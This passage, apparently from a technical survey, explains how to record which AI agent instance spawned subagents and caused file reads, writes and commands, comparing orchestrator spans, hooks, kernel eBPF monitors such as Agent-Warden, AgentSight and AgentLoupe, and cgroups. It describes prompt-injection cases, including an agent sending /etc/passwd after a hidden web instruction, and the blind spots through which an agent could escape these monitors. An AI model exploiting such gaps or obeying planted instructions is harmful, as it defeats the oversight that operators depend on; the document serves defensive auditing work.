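The orchestrator contains the code that creates a subagent, so it can record the spawn directly. At that point its variables hold the new instance's identifier, role and task, and it can also log which instance or user asked for the work. PROV's wasStartedBy relation suits this well, with the task message as the trigger and the orchestrator's run as the starter:

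```
wasStartedBy(run_of_A, task_message, orchestrator_run)
```

Developers who already use tracing will probably record the spawn as a span instead. OpenTelemetry is working on standard field names for generative AI, so that different tools can read each other's traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define two operations that could mark a spawn, `create_agent` and `invoke_agent`.

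Despite its name, `create_agent` is usually the wrong one. It describes setting up an agent at a remote service, such as a support assistant that then handles thousands of separate tasks. The `invoke_agent` operation asks an agent to do something. Its span has the kind CLIENT if the agent usually runs in a different process from its caller, and may have the kind INTERNAL if they share a process. The start of subagent A would therefore be an INTERNAL `invoke_agent` span, with fields such as these:

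| Field | Contents | When to include it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `invoke_agent` | Always |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | The agent's identifier | If applicable |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | A readable name, which could state the role | If available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The session or thread | If available |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model the agent uses | If available |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The chat history sent to the model | Only if the user opts in |

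The last row matters most to an investigator who wants to know what A was told to do. With the default settings, a trace can record that A started but omit its task.

The fields identify the agent that the orchestrator invoked, but not the agent that requested the invocation. If the orchestrator also creates a span for its own run, an analyst can find the requester by following the invoked agent's parent link to that span. If the collector has lost or discarded the parent span, the link points to a missing record.

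It is also easy to miscount spawns from these spans. The conventions' example value for `gen_ai.agent.id` is the sort of identifier a provider assigns to an agent's definition, so two instances of the same agent might share it. An orchestrator might also create a second `invoke_agent` span when it sends a follow-up message to B, which is already running. Developers can avoid both problems by giving every instance its own identifier and adding it to each of that instance's spans. A new `gen_ai.conversation.id` for each instance would also work.

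All the `gen_ai` fields in the table have the status "Development", so they may still change. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.41 separated the remote and local forms of `invoke_agent` and added an operation called `invoke_workflow`. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. The old official page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only directs readers to the new location.

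OpenTelemetry tells tracing libraries that use version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep their existing field names by default, and to switch only when a user requests the latest experimental version through an environment variable. Two components of the same system could therefore use different field names for a spawn. Anyone who keeps traces for years should store the version of the conventions with them.

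### Hooks in agent products

Many agent products can also run a user's own command or function when a chosen event occurs. Their makers call these "hooks", but these hooks are unrelated to the kernel's LSM hooks.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model starts a subagent by calling a tool named Agent. Three hook events are useful for recording this:

| Event | When it occurs | What it contributes |
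|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | Before the Agent tool runs | The request for a subagent |
| `SubagentStart` | When the subagent starts | `agent_id` and `agent_type` |
| `SubagentStop` | When the subagent finishes | The same two fields, its last message and the path of its transcript |

A `PreToolUse` record is evidence only of a request, because a hook can still block the call or the user may refuse permission. According to Anthropic, a call without a `subagent_type` also fails if the session has no general-purpose subagent to fall back on. `SubagentStart` is better evidence of a spawn, and Armadillo, an independent guide, lists it as an event that hooks can't block.

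However, `SubagentStart` doesn't include the task. The fields in the table come from another independent list, *update hooks reference 22→27*, which doesn't include the tool call's identifier either. If the model requests two subagents of the same type at once, a recorder may not be able to tell which request started which subagent. It should be able to match them later from the transcript, but a subagent that crashes may never reach `SubagentStop`, the event that supplies the transcript's path.

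The *Claude Code Hook Payload Spec*, also independent, found that the session's own transcript path was missing from `SubagentStart`, even though Anthropic's documentation lists it for every event. It also describes `agent_id` as present only inside a subagent, so if a subagent requests another one, the `PreToolUse` record should identify the subagent that made the request. The list of hook events above recently grew from 22 to 27, so a recorder needs testing after each upgrade.

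Hooks can also change what the agent does. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, hooks are functions that run in the application's own process. Anthropic warns that one type of hook can return a note that the automatic permission check may treat as the user's intent. A hook meant only for recording should return an empty result, which leaves the decision to the normal permission process.

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a similar system in which a file lists the commands to run for each event. But the data those commands receive depends on the harness, the code that runs around the model. According to Visual Studio Code's *Legacy Local hooks reference*, the Local harness accepts hook files written in a Claude-compatible format but sends its own version of the data. A script written for Claude Code might therefore run without an error but fail to find the field it needs. Microsoft plans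 to remove the Local harness in February 2027 and tells users to move to the Copilot harness, so users will have to test their scripts again.

Some tools try to hide these differences. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* describes an open-source program that collects OpenTelemetry data from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, installs hooks in the Cursor editor, and converts everything into one log. The events it collects from Cursor include prompts, commands and file edits, but the article doesn't mention subagent starts. Even when a product reports a spawn, someone has to translate the report into the common format. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, gave their monitor a common set of span types for nine agent frameworks, but still needed a separate adapter for each framework to map its model calls, tools and asynchronous operations onto those types.

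### Spawns outside the orchestrator's control

The orchestrator can record only the spawns that go through its own code. If A's tool call had run a shell command that launched a separate coding agent, the orchestrator would have logged an ordinary command. Only someone who recognised the program's name would know that another agent had started.

The orchestrator also can't show which part of a prompt a model acted on. It may have assigned A to prepare sales figures, but A might then read a file containing the words "send this to the following address". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark in which an agent followed such planted instructions in about a quarter of the test cases. The assigned task is still worth recording, but it isn't always the instruction behind an action.

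Whoever runs the orchestrator controls its records, and a faulty or compromised orchestrator can omit a spawn or name the wrong parent. HarnessAudit, a testing framework by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), collects evidence through channels the agents can't manipulate. It logs every tool call, resource access and message between agents, and saves the state of the environment before and after each run. The tests use mock services that the researchers control, which makes independent evidence much easier to collect than in a live system. Most of the violations they found involved access to resources or information passed between agents, so an orchestrator that logs spawns but not messages would miss many of them.

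### The model runtime

The model runtime has no specific event for a spawn. It receives a request that contains messages and usually a list of tools, and returns text or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover this exchange, again with the status "Development". When the orchestrator starts B, the runtime receives one more request, from the same customer as A's requests and probably with the same credentials.

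A gateway could try to infer the spawn from B's first request, which has a new system prompt and no earlier conversation. Later requests normally repeat earlier messages, so a request that doesn't continue any known conversation might belong to a new instance.

This guess can be wrong in two ways. When a conversation becomes too long, many orchestrators replace its older messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. The next request then begins with different messages, so an existing instance can look like a new one. Two instances with the same role and task may also begin with identical requests and look like one instance retrying its request.

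The runtime provides better evidence when a model requests the subagent through a tool call, as in Claude Code, because the model's response then contains the role and the task. But the request doesn't show that the subagent started, since the orchestrator may refuse it. If the orchestrator's own code decides when to start A and B, the runtime has no request to record.

The runtime can detect spawns reliably in two cases, when the caller passes it an identifier for each instance or when the provider runs the agents itself. The conventions give the OpenAI Assistants API and AWS Bedrock Agents as examples of remote agent services. A provider that runs the agents is also the orchestrator and can record every spawn. The customer records only the calls to the service and depends on the provider for a record of what happened inside it.

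The runtime's main strength is that it receives the exact text of each prompt. After B's tool reads report.csv, the contents appear in B's next request as the tool's result. A log of that request shows that the data reached B's model, while a kernel log shows only that it reached process 4100. OpenTelemetry makes content capture optional, so the operator has to turn it on to keep this text. Wang advises organisations to decide first who may read the prompts and how long to store them.

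A response can depend on more than the text of its prompt. An inference server can cache the results of earlier calculations to avoid repeating them. If the orchestrator abandons a step and removes it from the conversation, the server may still hold the results cached for that step. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven open-weight model families in which this leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the removed text was not in the request. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open between turns.

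The provider or gateway operator controls these records, so a compromised orchestrator can't rewrite them, though it can still send a false identifier. The runtime's records can also correct unintentional errors in the orchestrator's spans. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a span may name OpenAI as the provider when a gateway has sent the request to another company's model. OpenTelemetry therefore asks only for the instrumentation's "best knowledge" of the provider.

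### The tool executor

The tool executor handles a spawn only if the orchestrator treats spawning as a tool call, or if a command happens to start an agent program. Neither is true in the running example. But the executor can make a different connection that is very useful for provenance, between an agent's tool call and an operating-system process:

1. The orchestrator passes the call `python3 build_report.py` to the executor, along with A's identifier.
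2. The executor forks, and the kernel returns the child's process number, 4101.
3. The executor writes a record containing A's identifier, the tool call's identifier, the number 4101 and the time at which the process started.
4. When the command finishes, the executor adds its output and exit status.

The start time is necessary because Linux eventually reuses process numbers. Honeycomb, an observability company, documents an identifier for the tool call itself, along with the fields `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`. None of these is meant to hold a process number, so a developer has to add that number separately.

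B's file read doesn't create a process, but the executor performs the read, so it can record B's identifier, the path and whether the read succeeded. This makes the executor the best single source for this event.

The executor doesn't capture what happens inside the command. It gets the shell's process number but not that of the Python process the shell creates, and it doesn't record the write to report.csv. If a command starts a background process and exits, the executor may record the tool call as complete while the work continues.

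#### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that manages agents much as an operating system manages programs. Each agent instance has an AgentProcess object, which contains an identifier, a status, a message queue, permissions and a list of children. The spawn, fork and exec operations on these objects are named after operating system operations, but an AgentProcess doesn't have to correspond to a Linux process.

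A spawn therefore changes the system's state explicitly, so nobody has to infer it from a chat log. In the running example, A and B would each have an AgentProcess, and the parent's list of children would show who started them. Agent libOS can also link a model call to the resulting tool call, the permission that allowed it and the effect on an outside service.

It records such an effect in stages:

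1. It saves a record of the intended operation before doing anything.
2. It sends the operation to the component that will carry it out.
3. It records the outcome.

If the system crashes between the second and third stages, Agent libOS marks the outcome as unknown. It doesn't repeat the operation automatically, because the first attempt may have succeeded. The mark lets an investigator tell a completed operation from one that may not have happened, which isn't possible from a record of an LSM hook's approval alone.

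Zhang reports that Agent libOS passed all 33 tasks in one evaluation, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful denials. Those results measure how well it enforces permissions, not how completely it would record spawns or file writes. Agent libOS controls only operations that go through it and doesn't provide a kernel-level sandbox, so it would probably record A's shell command but not the script's write to report.csv. An administrator with access to its database can also alter the evidence stored there.

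#### Audit records in the harness

Shah and Kathrotia propose adding records to existing harnesses, without requiring a new runtime. They use "harness" to mean all the code that runs between model calls, including the orchestrator and the tool executor. Their design wraps each of eight operations that move information, such as compaction, rollback, tool actions and "delegation", their term for giving a task to a subagent.

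A delegation record contains:

- the task;
- the sources of the information passed to the subagent, and how far to trust them;
- the subagent's permissions;
- the result it returns.

The wrapper can check automatically that the subagent's permissions don't exceed its parent's. If the orchestrator starts both A and B and gives A's result to B, the list of sources in B's delegation record can identify that result by its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. An investigator can then follow the information from B back to A, whereas parent links between spans would lead from B only to the orchestrator.

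The harness must create this information itself. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which one planted line of text defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The check trusted a statement of origin inside a tool's output. Matching each output to the call the harness had issued fixed the problem.

Each record also includes the hash of the one before it. If someone edits or deletes a record, the hash stored in the next record no longer matches. This protection is still unusual. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works related to agent provenance and found little reporting of traces that reveal tampering. The hashes don't protect against an operator who can rewrite the whole log and recalculate them, or against a compromised harness that writes false records from the start. Shah and Kathrotia exclude both cases from their threat model. They also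 acknowledge that an agent might use a channel that the harness doesn't log, or flood the log with events.

Recording a delegation took a median of 15.3 microseconds and 530 bytes, which is negligible beside a model call. To find out whether the records were useful, Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 multi-step tasks and introduced faults into 120 of them. They then tried to identify the step responsible for each fault:

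| Records used | Correct steps out of 120 |
|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 13 |
| Tool calls only | 20 |
| Full audit records | 118 |
| Full audit records without the links between pieces of information | 58 |

The last row is the most informative because it isolates the contribution of the links. The difference between the first and third rows probably exaggerates the advantage in ordinary use, because Shah and Kathrotia chose faults, such as dropped instructions and reused approvals, that their records cover and standard spans largely leave out.

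### Process creation at the host kernel

The kernel records a spawn only when the new agent instance has its own process. If the orchestrator had launched A as a separate program, a collector would have logged the fork, the exec and the command line. If A started a coding agent from a shell, the collector would log the same details, while the orchestrator would log only a command. The kernel is therefore a good place to look for spawns that nobody declared. But nothing in the record would mark the program as an agent, so an analyst would have to recognise it.

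Agent-Warden, the eBPF monitor for AI agents that appeared earlier, relies on an administrator to identify the agents. The administrator selects one or more processes as roots, and Agent-Warden marks them. It then applies four rules to spread the mark:

1. **Process creation.** A child inherits its parent's mark. If a process runs exec, it keeps the mark, and the graph gains an edge from the old program to the new one.
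2. **Writing.** When a marked process writes to a regular file, the file receives the mark. Renaming the file doesn't remove it.
3. **Reading.** When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process receives the mark.
4. **Exit.** When a marked child exits, its parent receives the mark.

In the formal model, the mark is either 0 or 1. An event that carries influence from *x* to *y* updates the mark on *y* as follows:

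mark(*y*) = mark(*y*) OR mark(*x*)

Later events can't change a mark from 1 back to 0. The mark also doesn't identify the root it came from, so when several agents run on one machine, an analyst has to follow the graph's edges to find that root.

Because Agent-Warden ignores failed operations, a refused write to report.csv wouldn't mark the file.

#### A chain through a file

Cui and colleagues tested whether these rules could follow an agent's influence to a program that the agent had not started. They used this sequence:

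1. An agent runs a script, which writes a temporary file.
2. The script renames the file to target_cpuinfo.
3. An unrelated monitoring script on the same machine starts the `cat` command to read the renamed file.
4. The monitoring script writes to monitor.log.

The team also traced the agent application with Langfuse, a tracing platform. Its trace covered the application's own activity but ended before the monitoring script became involved. Agent-Warden's graph continued through the renamed file to `cat` and the monitoring script. The team repeated the test 30 times with each of two versions of Agent-Warden on each of two machines and found the expected chain every time.

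Langfuse could have connected the two programs if both had contained tracing code and passed a shared identifier. The test shows what happens without that setup, which is the normal situation for an unrelated script. Because the test used a prepared sequence with a known result, it is better evidence that the rules work as intended than that they would perform well on a busy machine. Cui and colleagues don't report a count of false links or lost events.

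The mark can outlast the agent. In the same workload, a separate process tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main task had ended, and Agent-Warden still linked the attempt to the agent. However, Agent-Warden stores the mark with the kernel's in-memory copy of the inode. A reboot erases the mark, and the kernel may discard the copy earlier if memory runs short, so a file left unused overnight could lose its mark.

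#### Deliberate false links

The exit rule creates some false links on purpose. In the test, `cat` read the marked file and the monitoring script wrote the log. The script would normally receive `cat`'s output through a pipe, but Agent-Warden doesn't yet track pipes. The exit rule makes up for this by treating any data a child process received as possibly used by its parent.

Passing a child process's mark to its parent when the child exits often marks the parent wrongly. Suppose an administrator's shell starts a virus scanner that reads report.csv and finds nothing. When the scanner exits, the shell receives the scanner's mark, and so does every file the shell writes and every program it starts from then on. Cui and colleagues accept such errors so that an agent can't break the provenance chain by working through short-lived child processes.

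The rule can also mark the wrong parent. If a process exits before its child does, Linux gives the child a new parent, often systemd, the program that manages background services on most distributions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule may then link the child to systemd. By the first rule, every service that systemd started afterwards would inherit the mark, which would soon make the mark nearly useless.

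#### Overhead and blind spots

Cui and colleagues measured Agent-Warden's overhead with 1,000 repetitions of a cycle that created processes, ran commands, and read, wrote and renamed files. On the ARM machine, both versions increased the running time by 3.5%. On the x86 machine, the increases averaged 0.2% and 1.1% over 90 rounds, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points. The workload generated events in bursts, so the missing count of lost events is more of a problem.

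Agent-Warden doesn't observe io_uring operations, memory-mapped files or network connections. It also uses one mark for all the threads in a process, so it couldn't separate subagents A and B even if they ran on different threads.

The host's administrator controls these records, and Agent-Warden treats the agent software as untrusted. To falsify the records, an agent would need control of the kernel or of the privileged program that loads the monitor. Records made by the orchestrator or the tool executor lack this protection when that component runs in the same process as the agents.

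### Four questions, four layers

The following table applies the running example's questions to each layer on its own. It assumes that the orchestrator and model runtime store message text, and that the tool executor receives an agent identifier with each call but the model runtime doesn't.

| Question | Orchestrator | Model runtime | Tool executor | Host kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started A and B? | **Answered.** Its code starts both and can record the parent. | **Not answered.** It receives new conversations without a parent. | **Not answered.** Neither spawn is a tool call. | **Not answered.** Neither spawn creates a process. |
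| Which agent instance caused the write to report.csv? | **Partly.** It links A to the command, but not the command to the write. | **Partly.** One conversation contains the request for the command, but not evidence of the write. | **Partly.** It links A to process 4101, but process 4102 writes the file. | **Partly.** It traces the write to process 4100, but not to A. |
| Which agent instance used the file? | **Partly.** It records B's request to read the file, but needs the executor's result to confirm the read. | **Partly.** The file's contents appear in one conversation, but it can't identify B or verify the source. | **Answered.** It reads the file itself and has B's identifier. | **Partly.** It records a read by process 4100, which A and B share. |
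| On what instruction did each instance act? | **Partly.** It has the user's request and the assigned tasks, but can't show which text the model followed. | **Partly.** It has the exact prompts, but can't show which text the model followed or who wrote it. | **Partly.** It has only the final tool calls. | **Partly.** It has the command line for A's tool call and nothing for B. |

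## Linking records from different layers

In the running example, the orchestrator's records connect subagent A to a shell command, and the kernel's records connect that command's processes to the write to report.csv. An investigator has to join the two sets of records to find out which agent instance caused the write. One way is to infer the links afterwards from shared details such as times, process numbers and text. The other is to attach an identifier to the work when it starts and include it in both sets of records.

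### How AgentSight infers links

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that works without changes to the agent. It reads the messages between the agent and its model, records what the agent's processes do, and matches the two.

The conversation is encrypted by the time it reaches the network. But the agent first passes its request as plain text to an encryption library such as OpenSSL, and the library later hands back the decrypted response. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the library functions that do this, SSL_write and SSL_read, and copies the text there. (eBPF developers call a probe on a function outside the kernel a uprobe.)

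Other eBPF programs report events such as new programs, file opens and network connections. They discard events from outside the agent's process tree before these leave the kernel. An ordinary background program then uses three signals to link the remaining events to model responses:

- Process lineage connects a child process to the agent that started it, through any number of forks and execs.
- Temporal proximity connects an event to a response that arrived shortly before it. The window is 100 to 500 milliseconds.
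- Argument matching looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the response in the arguments of later system calls.

In the running example, process 4100 receives a response containing `python3 build_report.py`. Shortly afterwards, its child 4101 execs a shell with the same text as an argument. The timing and the matching text are both evidence that the command came from that response. The name report.csv doesn't appear in the response, but process 4102, which writes the file, descends from the shell, so lineage connects the write to the command.

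This links the write to a model response. The request that produced the response normally contains subagent A's system prompt and task, so an analyst can trace the response to A by looking them up in the orchestrator's record of the spawn.

AgentSight also passes the linked trace to a second language model, which looks for suspicious behaviour and explains what it finds. If a link in the trace is wrong, the explanation may be wrong too.

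### What the tests measured

Zheng and colleagues measured overhead by running three tasks in Claude Code, three times each with AgentSight and three times without:

| Task | Without | With | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

Three runs is very few for an agent whose running time varies with the model's replies. However, *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for AgentSight in a comparison with its own monitor. AgentSight's overheads on three comparable tasks, each run five times, were 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. In the same experiment, compilation was 0.1% faster with a reduced version of the paper's own monitor than with no monitor, so differences of a percent or so are probably noise.

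The other tests were case studies. In one, an agent was building a C project whose README led it to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent obeyed and sent the machine's /etc/passwd file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37 and connected the web page to the theft, and the second model flagged the attack. In another, AgentSight monitored six Claude Code subagents working on one repository and produced 3,153 events after merging. The trace showed some subagents waiting for each other and retrying because of locked files. In a third, AgentSight recorded an agent repeating the same failed web search.

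None of this shows how often AgentSight's links are correct. Reducing 521 events to 37 makes a trace easier to read, but the 37 could include a wrong link or leave out something important. Measuring accuracy would require knowing the true source of each event and comparing it with the source AgentSight assigned. The six-subagent case would have been a good test, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many events AgentSight assigned to the right subagent. They also don't report event loss or how often the second model flags harmless activity.

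*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) introduces a collection of 4,047 sessions that pairs system-call traces with agent transcripts. Researchers could use it to test how accurately a method links the two kinds of record, but someone would first have to label the correct links.

### When the time window is ambiguous

Suppose that six subagents share one process, and that each receives a model response every 10 seconds on average, at random times. One of them opens a file, and the monitor looks back over the previous 500 milliseconds for the response that caused it. The other five subagents together receive 0.5 responses a second. The probability that at least one of those responses falls within the window is

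1 − e^(−0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 22%

With a window of 100 milliseconds, it is 1 − e^(−0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 5%. The same calculation for other numbers of subagents gives:

| Subagents | 100 ms window | 500 ms window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 6 | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 17% | 61% |

These rates are hypothetical. Orchestrators often start several subagents at once, so real responses may well arrive in clusters, which would make the ambiguity worse.

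A shorter window may begin after the right response has already arrived. For example, Claude Code may ask the user to approve a command, which usually takes longer than half a second. By the time the command runs, the only response in the window could belong to another subagent, so the monitor's only candidate would be wrong.

Process lineage can't show which subagent issued a command, because all six subagents run in the same process and every command descends from it. The remaining option is to link the records by matching arguments.

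### How far the text can be trusted

Argument matching works well for a command like `python3 build_report.py`, which probably appears in only one recent response, but badly for `git status` or a project's standard test command, which several subagents may run within seconds of each other.

Even a single agent often repeats the same command. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents on 144 runs of software tasks with two models. The agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of the runs with one model and 97% with the other, and in one case it did so 56 times. The text identifies the right agent here, but only the timing shows which of the 56 responses led to a particular execution of the command.

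The command that runs may also differ from the one the model wrote. A tool call passes through the harness, a shell and sometimes other programs, and each may interpret quotation marks and backslashes differently. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed shell calls from real coding sessions on Windows, without executing them, to see what each stage received. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. This figure may not hold on Linux, where AgentSight's probes run, but all ten harnesses in the study changed some calls.

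Simple text comparison can also treat records with the same meaning as different. If a model writes `cat "report.csv"`, the shell removes the quotation marks before it starts `cat`, so the exec record contains a different string. When Yang and colleagues tried string comparison on 35 pairs of calls that had not changed in meaning, it classified 15 as changed. They got better results by parsing both versions with the receiving program's own parser. A monitor that links records by their text should do the same.

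A hostile program can also exploit the race over system-call arguments to create a false match.

### Effects outside the process tree

Suppose A had installed a scheduled job that rewrites report.csv every hour. On Linux, a background service called cron would start the job, so it wouldn't descend from process 4100, and the response that requested it might be hours old. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would therefore miss the connection. They base this on AgentSight's design and leave a direct comparison to future work, but the reasoning seems sound.

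Their own monitor, AgentLoupe, infers much less after the event. It also reads model traffic through the encryption library, but when it recognises a new prompt, it immediately gives a numbered label to the thread that sent it. Child processes inherit the label. A file receives the label of a process that writes to it, and any process that later opens the file receives the label too. Agent-Warden follows files in a similar way, but its mark shows only that an agent was involved, whereas AgentLoupe's label identifies the exchange with the model.

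Bao and colleagues tested this with a scheduled job that opened a connection for an attacker. AgentLoupe traced the connection back through the job's files to the conversation that had created them. It also linked two sessions, one of which wrote a malicious instruction to a file that the other read and followed. The overhead was at most 8.0%.

The labels could still spread too far. When cron opens the labelled schedule, it receives the label, and unrelated jobs could then inherit it. AgentLoupe lets users set expiry times and exclude noisy paths, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how many links are false or missing. AgentLoupe could also confuse subagents that share a thread. If subagent B sends a prompt just before subagent A's tool call forks a shell, the shell may inherit B's label. Neither case study tests this.

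### The current AgentSight release

AgentSight has changed considerably since the 2025 paper. According to eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* page, version 1.0.29 can also read the session files that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI save on the user's machine, so some of its commands work without eBPF, including on Windows and macOS. AgentSight stores recordings in a database and can export model calls as OpenTelemetry spans.

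The session files are convenient, but the agent's own software writes them, so they lack some of the independence that made AgentSight attractive. An analyst should check whether an entry came from a probe or a session file before using it as evidence against a possibly compromised agent.

Claude Code and Node.js programs contain their own copy of the encryption library, so a probe on the system's copy captures none of their encrypted traffic. With this release, AgentSight also searches the program itself for the library's functions. It still can't read the Cursor editor's model traffic this way, so it relies on session files instead. The page gives the overhead as less than 3% of processor time, but the paper measured running time, and the overhead exceeded 3% on two of its three tasks. The page gives no figure for how accurately AgentSight links records.

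Another tool, AcTrail, infers when a process has spawned an agent. If a process starts `claude -p` and the new process then sends a request to a language model, AcTrail records an agent invocation and links it to the process that launched it. This identifies which new processes are agents, but it doesn't help with subagents that have no process of their own.

### An identifier in the environment

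Every Linux process has environment variables, a list of named text values that it normally inherits from its parent. A tool executor can put a trace identifier in this list before it starts a command. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, a specification with the status "Release Candidate", standardises how to do this. For A's command, it would work as follows:

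1. The executor makes a copy of its environment for the new process, so that A's identifier can't end up in a command that B starts.
2. It adds a variable called TRACEPARENT, which contains the identifiers of the trace and of A's tool-call span.
3. It starts the shell with this environment, and Python inherits it from the shell.
4. If build_report.py contains tracing code, the code reads the variable at start-up and makes its own span a child of A's.

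When the script has no tracing code, the variable is useful only if the kernel-level collector reads it. PASS recorded each process's environment, but a collector that logs only the command line will miss the identifier. A collector can read a process's starting environment from /proc if the process hasn't exited.

Claude Code supports this method. Anthropic says that shell commands inherit a TRACEPARENT for the current tool call when tracing is on, and that a subagent's spans appear under the call that started it. An application that starts Claude Code through the Agent SDK can also pass its own trace context to the new process, which links the agent's spans to the application's.

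But tracing is a beta feature that is off by default, and some of its other defaults could easily leave a gap:

- If the user sends model requests through a custom gateway, Claude Code stops passing TRACEPARENT to commands unless the user sets another variable.
- Commands don't inherit the settings that tell tracing code where to send its spans. A script may therefore know its parent span but have nowhere to report its own.
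- Interactive sessions ignore a TRACEPARENT from outside, although sessions started with `claude -p` use it. If A's command opened an interactive session, its spans would start a separate trace.
- Spans omit the details of tool inputs by default, so the link may lead to a tool call without its command.

The identifier also gets lost when a program starts a child with a clean environment, or when the work goes to a process that is already running. For long-running tool servers, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, puts the trace context in a field of each request. The server can then link its spans to the right caller. But if it handles requests from several agents in one process, its kernel records have the same ambiguity as those of process 4100.

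The variable adds fewer than 100 bytes to each process's environment, so most of the effort goes into adding tracing code to the programs that need it. Security is a bigger weakness, because any program can change the variable before starting a child, and other processes may be able to read it. OpenTelemetry warns against using it for sensitive information. An identifier stored in the environment is therefore weak evidence about a malicious program, though it is a reasonable way to link records from other programs.

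### A cgroup for each agent instance

A cgroup identifies processes without their cooperation. A child process starts in its parent's cgroup, and an eBPF program can include the cgroup's ID in every event, as Houssel and colleagues did in their benchmarks. If the executor puts A's commands in one cgroup and B's in another, the ID distinguishes the two sets of commands even if a program clears its environment.

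AgentCgroup shows how to link records from different layers without changing the agent, although its purpose is to limit memory and processor use. It replaces the shell with a wrapper. Whenever the agent runs a command through `bash -c`, the wrapper creates a cgroup named with the process ID and time, moves the command into it, and deletes the cgroup when the command finishes.

Provenance would require two additions. The wrapper has no record of which subagent requested the command, so the executor has to pass it that information. The kernel's events identify the cgroup by number, and the directory holding its name disappears, so the wrapper also has to save a record such as "cgroup 8812 = agent A, call 17" before the command starts.

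The wrapper covers only commands that go through `bash -c`, so it wouldn't cover B's file read or a tool that starts Python directly. A process with permission to change the cgroup hierarchy could also move itself out of its cgroup, so the agent's commands shouldn't run with that permission.

Container software can also make records harder to link. *TideSand* (2026) adapted AgentCgroup for comparison, but the mechanism that ran commands inside its containers didn't allow a separate cgroup for each call. The adapted version had to use one cgroup for the whole sandbox, which would have mixed the commands of any subagents that shared it.

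Zheng, Yang and colleagues describe the wrapper's overhead as negligible but don't report a separate measurement. A full container for each instance would add much more overhead. In their study, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total task time.

### A log of the processes the executor starts

A tool executor that logs process numbers doesn't have to pass anything to the command. An analyst takes the number 4101 from its record of A's call, finds it in the kernel's log, and follows the process's children to the write:

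```
orchestrator    spawned agent A
orchestrator    agent A made tool call 17
tool executor   call 17 started process 4101
kernel          process 4101 created process 4102
kernel          process 4102 wrote report.csv
```

Each line shares a value with the next, so the analyst doesn't need a time window or a text match. The chain depends on the kernel-level collector keeping the record of 4102's creation. A cgroup number would still be available without that record, because it also appears in the write event.

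Matching records by process number is harder with containers, which usually have their own numbering. An executor inside a container might log the shell as process 17 while the host's kernel-level collector logs it as 4101. Either both must record the same number, or the executor must also log which container it is in. Matching also fails if the executor runs the command through a container service. The number it gets back may belong to the program that made the request, while the command runs as a descendant of the service.

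The start time in the executor's record has to come from a clock that both logs use. Linux publishes a process's start time in /proc, measured from when the machine booted. The executor can read it even for a very short command, because Linux won't reuse the process ID until the parent has collected the child's exit status.

This method adds one small log entry per tool call. The command can't alter the entry unless it can write to the executor's log, but a compromised executor can assign the process to the wrong agent.

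### Both subagents in the running example

The kernel has no record of either spawn, so the most that any method can do is link the spawned instances to the effects of their work. The results for A and B are quite different:

| Method | A's write to report.csv | B's read of report.csv |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Finds the shell by time and text, then follows its children | Finds B's response by time and file name |
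| Environment variable | Works if a span or the collector captures the variable | Doesn't work |
| Cgroup | Works if the executor creates one for A | Doesn't work |
| Executor's process log | Finds process 4101, then follows its children | Doesn't work with the process number alone |

B's read happens inside process 4100, where both subagents share one environment, one cgroup and one process number. Changing any of these during the read wouldn't help, because the change would also apply to A's work in that process.

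Inference has an advantage here because B's response requests a read of report.csv, and process 4100 opens that file shortly afterwards. Matching the two is still a guess, but a good one unless A requests the same file at about the same time.

The tool executor can do better, because it knows that it is reading the file for B. It can add the thread number to its record of the read, along with the times at which the read started and finished:

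```
tool executor   agent B, report.csv, thread 4100, 10:42:07.310 to 10:42:07.314
kernel          thread 4100 opened report.csv at 10:42:07.312
```

If the tool performs an ordinary blocking read, the thread can't switch to A's task until the read ends, so any file operation on that thread between the two times must belong to B's call. OmegaLog similarly uses a program's log lines to separate units of work. CamFlow's application interface would allow an even closer link, because the executor could attach B's identifier to the open file.

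The argument fails if the tool reads files asynchronously. The thread may then run A's task before B's read has finished, and many libraries hand the read to a helper thread with a different number. The executor would have to log the helper's number, but the library may not provide it. A simpler solution is to read the file in a short-lived child process started for B. All three kinds of identifier would then work for B as they do for A, but each read would require a new process.

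## Choosing and testing a capture design

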